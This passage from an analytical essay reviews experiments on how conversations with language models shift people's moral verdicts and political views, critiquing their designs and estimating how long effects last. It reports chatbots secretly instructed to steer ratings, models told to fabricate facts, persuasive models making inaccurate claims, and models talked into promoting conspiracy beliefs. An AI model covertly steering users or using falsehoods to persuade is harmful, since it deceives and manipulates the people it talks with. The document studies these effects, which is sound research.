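The students who read Rachels are in a similar position. They can return to the essay, look for a reply, and decide whether enjoyment is too weak a reason to justify the suffering. Some might be uneasy to learn that they had no comparable session on the arguments for eating meat. A critic could say that any competent one-sided lesson would move unsettled students toward its side. That is possible, and a class on the opposing arguments would be a fair test. However, the students who studied charitable giving did not end up with different views on it from the other students, so teaching does not change opinion on every topic.

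The canvassing result is harder to judge. A voter who learns that the arguments alone did nothing, and that his attitude changed only when the canvasser also shared stories and listened kindly, might feel manipulated. Or he might think that the stories taught him what life is like for an undocumented immigrant, which the arguments had left out, and that he had been too defensive to take this in before. If he is right, the canvasser's kindness only made him less defensive, and he has a good reason to keep his new attitude. Someone who took Hume's impartial point of view would also ask whose stories the voter had not heard, such as that of a neighbour who lost a job to a lower-paid worker.

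People who learn of the trick with the glued strip of paper may still have reason to keep their new views, because the participants who changed most had also produced arguments, and some of those arguments may have been good. The strip itself is no reason for a moral view, but someone who defended the reversed answer could examine what she said, find it more convincing than anything she can say for her original answer, and keep the new view on that basis. The trick would explain why she thought of the argument, but it would not be her reason for believing it, just as a person can learn a sound proof from a book she opened by mistake.

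A participant who comes to accept the answer she was shown should still be suspicious of her new view, because she would probably have found arguments for her original answer if the experimenters had asked her to defend that instead. To judge fairly, she would have to argue for both sides, but Strandberg and colleagues' participants argued only for the answer they were shown.

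## How conversations with language models change moral judgments

Strandberg and colleagues' participants had to think of their own reasons for the answer on the page. A language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text in reply to what a user writes, can supply the reasons instead. A researcher can set the model to argue for a moral view with one group of people and for the opposite view with a similar group, then compare the two groups' judgments.

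### Early experiments with ChatGPT's advice

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some replies recommended the sacrifice and others recommended against it. The researchers then had 1,851 Americans each read one of these replies before judging either Switch or the footbridge case (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They attributed the reply to ChatGPT in half the conditions and to a moral advisor in the other half.

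Among people who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 percent approved of pushing the man if the reply favoured the sacrifice, against 25 percent if it opposed it. Verdicts on Switch also followed the advice. Nobody judged the cases without advice, so the 38-point gap does not measure how far each reply moved people's judgments. The researchers also analysed only the 767 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. Attentive readers are probably easier to influence than people who skim, so the gap among all participants may have been smaller.

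Four in five of these participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. The advice was randomly assigned, so without it the groups should have answered alike. But the verdicts people said they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read, so some people must have been wrong about how they would have answered.

The same team repeated the footbridge experiment in May 2023 and removed the arguments from half of the replies, leaving a bare recommendation. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that this made no detectable difference among the 1,269 people they analysed. When the advice came with an argument, 70 percent approved of pushing after advice to push and 27 percent after advice not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Krügel and his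 co-authors think that people find a dilemma unpleasant and welcome any advice as a way out. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers seemed to want. A change of verdict after reading an argument therefore does not show that the argument caused the change.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two further studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. This is hard to reconcile with the large shifts in judgments about the footbridge case, which are a standard example of judgments based on negative emotion.

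People in these experiments read the advice before giving a verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) instead challenged people's verdicts after they had given them. Their 130 Japanese participants, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over, judged Switch and the footbridge case. Each person then read aloud a list of arguments against their own verdict. The researchers had generated these arguments beforehand with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Afterwards, 32 percent reversed their verdict on Switch and 37 percent on the footbridge case.

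Without a control group, we cannot tell how many participants would have changed their minds anyway, as some people did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest. Tamura's participants answered twice in one session, which should reduce random changes. But just before the second answer, an experimenter reminded them of their first and showed them a case against it, which puts some pressure on people to change their answer.

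The footbridge result is still notable because that verdict barely changed in the order experiments. Only 35 of the 130 people initially approved of pushing, and 48 reversed their verdict, so at least 13 who had condemned the push came to accept it. Reversals were more common among people who had found a case difficult and, for Switch, among those who had felt less sure of their answer. Trust in AI did not predict reversals.

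### How to measure two inclinations separately

A person's verdict on Push depends both on how much she minds causing harm and on how much weight she gives to the number of people saved. Philosophers call a moral view deontological if it forbids some acts whatever good they do, and utilitarian if it judges acts by their overall consequences. Someone may approve of pushing because she cares a great deal about consequences or because she doesn't much mind causing harm, and we can't tell which from a single verdict. In 2013, Conway and Gawronski adapted a method from memory research, called process dissociation, to estimate deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

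The method uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a pair in which a driver cannot brake in time to avoid a mother and child. In one version, the driver can swerve but will then hit an old woman. This dilemma is incongruent because aversion to harm counts against swerving and the number of lives counts in favour. In the other version, the driver would hit a group of children by swerving. This dilemma is congruent because both considerations count against swerving.

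Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer. If it does not, let D be the probability that aversion to harm settles it. If neither does, she accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, she rejects the harm if either consideration settles the matter. In an incongruent one, she rejects it only if outcomes do not decide and aversion to harm does. So:

- P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D
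- P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D:

- U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)
- D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject the harm in three of ten incongruent dilemmas. On the usual measure they look equally utilitarian. But in the ten congruent dilemmas, where the harm does no overall good, Anna rejects it in nine and Ben in only four. Anna's U, which measures concern for outcomes, is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and her D, which measures concern about harm, is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Ben's U is 0.1 and his D is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. Anna therefore cares more than Ben about both harm and outcomes.

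Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, tested the method on 1,010 people and found that the scores were unreliable for individuals. The formulas also give equal weight to very different dilemmas, from swerving a car to killing the young Hitler. The divisor in the formula for D approaches 0 as U approaches 1, so small differences in a person's answers then produce large differences in D. These problems matter less when researchers compare groups, because errors in individual scores tend to average out. A high U does not mean that someone is a utilitarian in the philosophers' sense, since it is not associated with the belief that people are obliged to do as much good as they can.

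### Two models with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, programmed two GPT-4o chatbots, one to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas on their own. A week later, each participant was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with it, in about two and a half exchanges on average, and then gave a verdict. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again without a chatbot.

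The table gives the average scores. Zero is roughly the average over everyone and all three rounds, and one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (aversion to harm) | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| D (aversion to harm) | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| U (concern for outcomes) | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
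| U (concern for outcomes) | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two groups started out alike. Right after the conversations, they differed by d = 0.90 on D and d = 0.98 on U. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A difference of 0.73 would put the average person in the utilitarian group above about 77 percent of the deontological group on U. With about 60 people per group, the true differences at two weeks could plausibly be about 0.2 to 0.9 for D and 0.4 to 1.1 for U.

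About 59 percent of the difference between the groups therefore persisted for D, and about 74 percent for U. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which understates it for D. Their conclusion that the change in D partly fades while the change in U remains stable is not well supported. In the groups whose scores had risen, D fell by 0.23 and U by 0.16. Only the fall in D was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar for the study to show that one kind of change lasts longer than the other.

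Both groups in this study talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. People who judge the same twenty dilemmas twice may answer differently the second time even without a conversation, so the rise from a person's first score to her second cannot all be attributed to the conversations. But this should affect both groups equally, and participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the difference between the groups shows that the choice of chatbot mattered. Some of that difference remained two weeks later. However, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds. If those who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, the people who stayed would look more persuaded than the full group.

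A harder problem is that the final round reused the twenty dilemmas people had discussed, so a participant who remembered deciding that the driver should swerve could give that answer again without having changed her general outlook. Lyu and colleagues think that two weeks is long enough to limit this, and infer that people had internalised the arguments. New dilemmas would have tested that inference directly. The study shows that verdicts on particular cases lasted for two weeks, but it is weaker evidence that people came to think differently about cases they had not discussed.

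It also doesn't show that the arguments persuaded people, since people could easily tell from the conversations which answer each chatbot favoured. In the footbridge experiment by Krügel and his co-authors, a bare recommendation influenced people as much as a reasoned one. To separate the two influences, researchers would need a third chatbot that gave a verdict on each case without reasons.

### Effects on policy views

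The second study, with 274 Americans, addressed some of these problems by adding a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot and by asking about matters that the conversations had not covered. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.77) and lower on U (d = −0.75). Those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on U (d = 0.67), and their D was about the same as the control group's. So each chatbot changed people's judgments, and the first study's result was not just an effect of reading the dilemmas again.

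Everyone then rated eleven new policies that their local government might adopt, including legal abortion on request, compulsory organ donation, a ban on private gun ownership, and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both from 1 to 7.

In a mediation analysis, Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the deontological chatbot raised D and how much lower support for a policy was among people with a higher D. They multiplied the two figures to get an indirect effect. The indirect effect on agreement was largest for abortion, at −0.52 points. It was negative and statistically significant for ten of the eleven policies, all but the death penalty. The indirect effect on voting was negative and significant for all eleven. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect through U on any policy.

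Lyu and colleagues had predicted this difference. People who care about consequences can disagree about what a gun ban would do, so caring more about consequences need not push them in the same direction. Someone who is more afraid of doing wrong may prefer to leave things as they are. The policies that people turned against do not all belong to one political side, which fits this explanation. But every policy was a proposed change, so the results could reflect either a dislike of change or objections to the policies themselves. Asking people about repealing existing laws would help separate the two.

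The analysis is also less secure than the comparison of D and U scores, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots but not to levels of D. Conway and Gawronski found that religious people tend to score higher on D, and religious people may oppose abortion and assisted dying for reasons unrelated to the conversations about trolleys. The analysis would then attribute some of their existing opposition to the chatbot. Comparing average support for each policy in the deontological and control groups would avoid this problem, and that difference could be small even where the indirect effect is sizeable. The significant results for the eleven policies are not independent confirmations, because they all depend on the same D scores. People also rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a day.

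### A chatbot that moved ratings towards the middle

Lyu and colleagues gave each person a chatbot with a fixed outlook. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead based the direction of persuasion on each person's first answer. Their 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong, mostly students in their early twenties, rated eight mildly wrong acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

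After four of the ratings, the participant spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that ran on a model by the Chinese company ByteDance. The chatbot was told to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, without revealing which it was trying to do. It could bring up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role to make an act seem worse, or the pressures on the person and whether the damage could be repaired to make it seem milder. After the other four ratings, the participant chatted for five minutes about something unrelated, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. Everyone rated the act again right after each conversation, and 47 people did so a third time about two weeks later.

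When the chatbot aimed for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. This figure comes from only 26 people, because the others had not rated any of the discussed acts low enough. When the chatbot aimed for a more lenient view, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. The average barely changed in the control conversations. The discussions had little lasting effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved.

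Teng and colleagues infer that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, and the design makes it hard to know what caused them. Under the rule, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. Some people who rate an act at 8 are in a severe mood or have misjudged the scale, and their next rating will tend to be lower. This regression to the mean works in the same direction as the chatbot. The average for the control conversations does not show this because the high ratings that fall and the low ratings that rise cancel out.

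To check for regression to the mean, the researchers split the control ratings into those above and below 5. Neither set changed significantly within the session, while ratings of the discussed acts did, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, the high control ratings had also fallen significantly, although nobody had discussed those acts. Teng and colleagues treat this as support for persistence, since the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change further while the control ratings did. But it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If the control ratings fell after the session and the others did not, the gap between them narrowed, so some of the apparently lasting change would have happened without a chatbot. Comparing the full two-week change in high ratings with and without a discussion would settle the question.

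The control conversations also never mentioned the act. Discussing the manager's decision neutrally with anyone might make a person judge it less severely, because she would think of circumstances she had overlooked. The study's design does not separate this effect from steering. The average ratings stayed on their original side of the midpoint throughout, so the typical participant did not adopt the opposite view.

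Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion. But it is unclear what "convincing" means when the topic is cats and dogs, and people can notice that someone is steering them and still think he makes good points. Asking participants whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their rating would have been a better test.

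The study does support the modest claim that five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change a person's rating changes it more than five minutes of small talk does. A larger study could randomly assign the direction in which the chatbot argues, whatever the person's first rating, so that some people with severe views would hear reasons to be more severe. Regression to the mean and persuasion would then sometimes move ratings in opposite directions, so researchers could separate their effects.

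### Newer models and charitable giving

The studies by Tamura, Lyu and their colleagues appeared in 2026 but used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The trials with newer models that come closest to moral conduct concern charitable giving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm in asking people to give real money. The researchers instructed the model to rely on one strategy, providing information about the impact of a donation. The advantage over human persuaders that they had found in earlier tests of attitudes carried over to donations.

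*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) finds that language models write more persuasive appeals than people do, whether or not the appeals are tailored to the reader. It cites a 2024 trial in which a personalised conversation with a chatbot led people to give more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did.

However, a donation does not show that someone's moral view has changed. A person who already thought she should help may give more once she learns how much good her money can do. To detect a change in her view, the researchers would have to ask whether she now thinks that people ought to give. Moral beliefs can also concern matters of fact. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people interacted with either a model trained only on text from before 1930 or the much newer GPT-5.5. Those who used the model trained on older text became less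 inclined to think that people in the past were morally better than people today. This is a change in their beliefs about history, and it does not show whether their views about what is right also changed.

Trials of political persuasion are far larger than any of these studies, and some follow participants for a month or more, but the evidence on verdicts about moral cases covers at most two weeks.

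### The same method, opposite directions

The most important result for ideal reflection is that Lyu and colleagues' two groups came away leaning towards different principles. The groups were similar, and they discussed the same twenty dilemmas for about the same time with the same underlying model, but the researchers pushed them in different directions. Earlier studies of argument usually pushed everyone one way, so when students changed their views after the class on meat, for example, one could think they had simply learned something.

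The two groups moved apart, whereas both should have moved the same way if discussing the dilemmas had mainly corrected a common mistake. For at least one group, then, the direction of change depended on which considerations the chatbot raised rather than on the quality of thinking that conversation encourages. One group may still have moved toward the truth. A utilitarian would say that one group learned something and the other picked up a prejudice, and a deontologist would say the reverse. Neither can appeal to the method to show who is right, since it was the same for both groups.

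The two outlooks are less opposed than they may appear. In the first study, the utilitarian chatbot raised concern for outcomes without reducing aversion to harm, and the deontological chatbot raised aversion to harm without significantly reducing concern for outcomes. A person could in principle take on both changes and feel more torn over Push, but she would still have to decide whether to push. On the formulas above, the chance that she rejects an incongruent harm is (1 − U) × D, so a higher U lowers it and a higher D raises it. If Anna has a U of 0.6 and a D of 0.75, her chance of rejecting the harm is 30 percent. If talking to the utilitarian chatbot raised her U to 0.8, that chance would fall to 15 percent. If talking to the deontological chatbot instead raised her D to 0.95, it would rise to 38 percent.

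Unlike the two Claras, who had no argument to examine, both versions of Anna could give reasons for their verdicts. Each Anna could also learn that someone had built her chatbot to support one side, and conclude that she should hear the other. If each then talked to the other chatbot, they might reach the same view, and the first conversation would have been an incomplete step. Or the first conversation might shape how each heard the second. Similarly, Stanley and colleagues' participants rated reasons on their own side more favourably once they had chosen. Lyu and colleagues' participants each talked to only one chatbot. The researchers could have found out which happens by giving each group the other chatbot in a fourth round and then testing everyone on dilemmas that nobody had discussed.

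## How language models change political views, and how much of the change lasts

The studies of moral verdicts followed people for at most two weeks after a conversation with a language model. Political persuasion researchers have recontacted thousands of people after one month and, in one project, after about ten months. Views about policies depend on facts as well as values, so these trials do not directly show how long a new verdict on Push would last. But they are the longest follow-ups of conversations with models, and the best evidence on whether a change of view keeps fading or levels off.

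### The standard trial

Suppose Clara takes part in one of these trials. A website shows her a policy statement, such as "The government should build more social housing." She rates her agreement from 0 to 100 and explains her answer in a text box. The website then randomly assigns her to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, she chats by text with a language model instructed to persuade her of the statement. In the control group, she has no such conversation. Afterwards, she rates the statement again.

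As in other studies of persuasion, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation, which excludes changes caused only by answering the same question twice. Researchers also adjust for each person's first rating. This makes the estimate more precise, because most of the differences between people's second ratings existed before the conversation.

### What makes a model persuasive

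*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three trials of this kind, involving 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 positions on political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all the versions the researchers tried, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

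A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's political views 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did.

The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that human persuaders use, drawing out the person's own views before arguing and connecting the policy to her moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The size of the model mattered less than how its developers refined it after the initial training. Models given ten times as much computation in the initial training were about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later refinement were 3.5 points apart. Giving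 the model information about the person added only 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of the variation in persuasiveness by the number of factual claims a model made. They used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, though the true value could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.99. Across every version of the trials, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

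The researchers assigned the instructions to models at random, so the instructions must have caused the differences between the models. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately. Telling a model to supply evidence may also make it sound more expert, and people may respond to that.

### Models against expert humans

Several of the same researchers then compared models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated one of ten statements about UK policy, chatted by text with a model or a person without being told which, and rated the statement again. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and all were instructed to supply information.

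| Persuaders | Who they were | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major competition | 8.3 points |
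| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight more hours of training | 9.7 points |
| Models | Six models from four companies | About 13 points |

The debaters had a good chance to win, since they chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the model would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect and, after allowing for chance, found nobody who did better than the models' average.

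The models lost their advantage when the researchers limited the length and speed of their messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words in under a second. Models held to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted models.

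The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed models about 12. The researchers conclude that the models' advantage probably comes from how much information they can supply. This fits most of the results, but it fits the comparison with the coached debaters poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, so the coached debaters must have made between four and five. The slowed models made more than twice as many claims and were no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or won people over partly in other ways.

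The advantage may also depend on the setting. These people were all strangers who typed to each other, whereas canvassers usually speak aloud. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than a debating champion.

### Whether people respond to good reasons

The evidence suggests that people hardly notice whether a persuader's claims are true. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot and with how far people's views moved. If people changed their minds because the models gave them good reasons, we would expect true claims to persuade them more than false ones.

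The question about lying is an imperfect test, because someone can suspect that a claim is wrong without thinking that her partner made it up. Another limitation is that a language model judged accuracy, although in the 2025 trials a similar automated check agreed well with two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

About 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 trials passed that check, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. A model that produces claims quickly may run out of true ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* goes further and describes models as equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate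 information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested the effect of lying.

A person can reasonably be moved by claims they cannot check. If four out of five claims are true and Clara has nine minutes, she does better to give them some weight than to ignore them all. If she makes a mistake, it is to treat the claims as a fair sample of the evidence when the model has given her only claims that support one side.

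The 2026 team mentions three reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If Clara changed her mind for either of the first two reasons, she could defend the change after checking the claims. If the length of the list moved her, she would have no reason to keep her new view once she realised this, since a model can produce a long list for either side.

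In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle argues that the ideal of letting the better argument win requires people to have reliable information about many positions. Each participant in these trials heard the case for one position, and some of it was false. Someone with full information would discard the false claims and look for the missing ones. The trials therefore show how much present opinions depend on which claims people happen to hear, but much less about what better-informed people would think.

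### Voters and conspiracy theories

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues examined views of candidates before national elections in three countries, including the United States in 2024 and Canada in 2025. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is less than half the average effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. A smaller effect is what we would expect if firmly held views are harder to shift, since people tend to have firm views of candidates as well known as these.

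According to a summary by one of the researchers (Rand 2025, *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*), the models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this difference in accuracy arose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful, and they attribute it to imbalances in the models' knowledge. If they are right, voters could get information of different quality from equally honest models, depending on which candidate each model supports.

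The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, and some may have resisted for that reason, while others who agreed to chat with a machine may have been unusually open to it. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint, since a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The comparison with experts gives some idea of this for policies. Of the people who began by opposing a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of them would have crossed the midpoint anyway, as people in the retest studies did, but that cannot explain the difference between models and humans.

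Conspiracy theories are a useful contrast because they concern facts. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that dialogues with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted through a two-month follow-up. If a model's good evidence persuades someone that NASA did not stage the moon landings, her new belief is closer to the truth, and anyone else who weighs the same evidence properly should revise their beliefs in the same direction.

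*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a 2026 paper by Costello and other colleagues, which found that models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So a change of mind doesn't prove progress, even on a factual question. But if two people disagree about the moon landings, we can find out who is wrong by examining evidence that doesn't depend on what either of them would conclude. On moral questions, only a moral realist can count on such an independent check.

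### One month and ten months later

After a month, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned people from their first trial, who had each had up to two conversations. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o, 36 percent of the first conversation's immediate effect remained, and 42 percent of the second's. An effect of about 9 points would thus have shrunk to between 3 and 4. The referees of Lin and colleagues' paper report a similar figure from an earlier draft, in which around a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

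In September 2026, the team that had compared models with experts invited all of its participants back. In the trials of political attitudes, 2,782 people, about seven in ten of those who had taken part, rated the same statements again 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10). Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

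At the follow-up, the models were still 1.5 points ahead of the humans (0.5 to 2.4). About 14 percent of the models' original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans', but the human figure is so uncertain that the true shares may be equal. People were about as likely to return after talking to a model as after talking to a human, and the models' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for those who did not return. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models preregistered for the original trials.

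An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from people telling researchers what they want to hear. At follow-up, the models' effects had not faded faster than the humans' effects. Psychologists expect a change of view to fade sooner if the person did not think hard about the arguments, so this result counts against the worry that models persuade people by sending nearly 300 words at once, which leaves little time to think of objections.

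The researchers ran a separate follow-up on donations. In the original trial, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, people who returned received a new £1 bonus and could again donate any part of it. Neither effect was still detectable, and the model's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0).

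The data do not show that changes in behaviour fade more completely than changes in opinion. If 14 percent of the original 14.7-pence lead had survived, it would now be about 2 pence, which is well inside the reported range and too small for the trial to detect.

### How the change fades

A simple model of fading is that a change of view loses the same proportion every month. If a share *s* survives each month, then *s*ⁿ remains after *n* months. Taking the middle of Hackenburg and colleagues' two figures, *s* is 0.39:

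- after two months, 0.39² ≈ 15 percent remains
- after three months, 0.39³ ≈ 6 percent remains
- after ten months, 0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.008 percent remains

On this model, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The follow-up instead found 1.9 points, about 14 percent of the original effect. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.4 points, is 3 percent of the original. The decay therefore seems to slow and leave part of the effect in place.

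The calculation combines two different trials, and the gap between their results may have causes other than fading that slows over time. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o with a mixture of instructions, while the ten-month figure comes mostly from newer models that all used facts. The newer models' effects may have faded more slowly from the start. If 82 percent of the remaining change survived each month, about 14 percent would be left after ten months, with no slowing in the rate. In that case, the share remaining after one month would have been about twice as large for the newer models as for GPT-4o, but nobody measured the newer models' effects at that point.

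If the two figures do belong on the same curve, perhaps a seventh of the change is permanent and the rest disappears within a few months, or perhaps the change never stops fading. Falling from 39 percent to 14 percent between the first month and the tenth works out to a loss of about 11 percent a month, and at that rate about 3 percent would remain after two years. A further follow-up of the same people could show which is right, although an effect of less than half a point would be very hard to detect.

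Most of the immediate change thus behaves like a passing bias, though a small part may last. How much the lasting part matters for someone's eventual view depends on how it is spread across people. An average lasting change of 1.9 points could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable to the policy, which would rarely change anyone's conclusion. It could also mean that one person in 25 moved by nearly 50 points and stayed there, in which case the conversation would have entirely changed those few people's positions. To find out which is closer to the truth, the researchers would need to compare changes in individual ratings with those in the control group.

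### How far policy attitudes are moral views

A person's rating of a policy depends on both their beliefs about what the policy would do and their judgments about what is worth doing. Suppose Clara thinks the state should house people who cannot afford a home, if it does not cost too much. A model tells her that building social housing would save money on emergency accommodation, and her agreement with the policy rises from 50 to 60. She has changed her belief about costs but not her moral view. If she later learns that the claim was false, she has good reason to return to 50.

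The issues in the trials were of this mixed kind. Hackenburg and colleagues drew on healthcare, immigration, taxation, climate change and other areas of British politics, with topics such as mortgage rates and public sector strikes. People can change their minds about any of these by learning something about the economy. Instructing the models to supply facts worked well, which suggests that people mostly changed their minds this way.

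The models that appealed to moral values generated arguments that the policy fitted values the person already held, not arguments for changing those values. The weak results for this technique therefore do not confirm that values are harder to move than beliefs. They show at most that current models are not good at making such arguments, or that people do not need much help to connect a policy with their own values.

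The trials therefore do not measure how far conversation changes moral views. A person's attitude toward a policy could shift by 10 points while her moral views stayed the same. A moral change could also go unnoticed, for example if she came to think that homelessness was a graver wrong than she had thought. To separate changes in moral views from changes in beliefs about a policy's effects, researchers could ask people after the conversation what they now believe the effects are and, separately, how much those effects matter. They could also tell everyone the true effects at the start, so that only a change in values could move the rating.

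Lyu and colleagues' chatbots provide some indirect evidence on moral views. They argued from moral principles instead of statistics and changed verdicts for two weeks, but nobody has followed a change of that kind for ten months. Changes in moral views could last longer than changes in policy attitudes, because people can forget a fact, while a principle applies to new cases and so may keep coming up. They could also fade sooner, because a person may give up a principle as she meets cases where it conflicts with her other convictions. The political trials cannot settle this, because a person who returns to her old rating of a housing policy may have forgotten the figures or heard better ones.

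### Whether repeated conversations would add up

All of these figures describe the effect of a single conversation about an issue. Participants in the comparison with experts could take part several times, but within each trial they discussed a different issue each time. Outside experiments, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and someone who cares about housing or abortion may discuss it many times, often with the same model.

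If each conversation causes some permanent change and these changes add up, the total could become large. Suppose a person has a conversation about the same policy every month for a year, and each one permanently moves her view by 1.9 points. The total permanent change would be about 23 points, nearly twice the immediate effect of a single conversation. If instead none of the change were permanent and 39 percent of each effect survived from month to month, she would be about 21 points above her starting point right after the last conversation, but would lose almost all of this within half a year of stopping.

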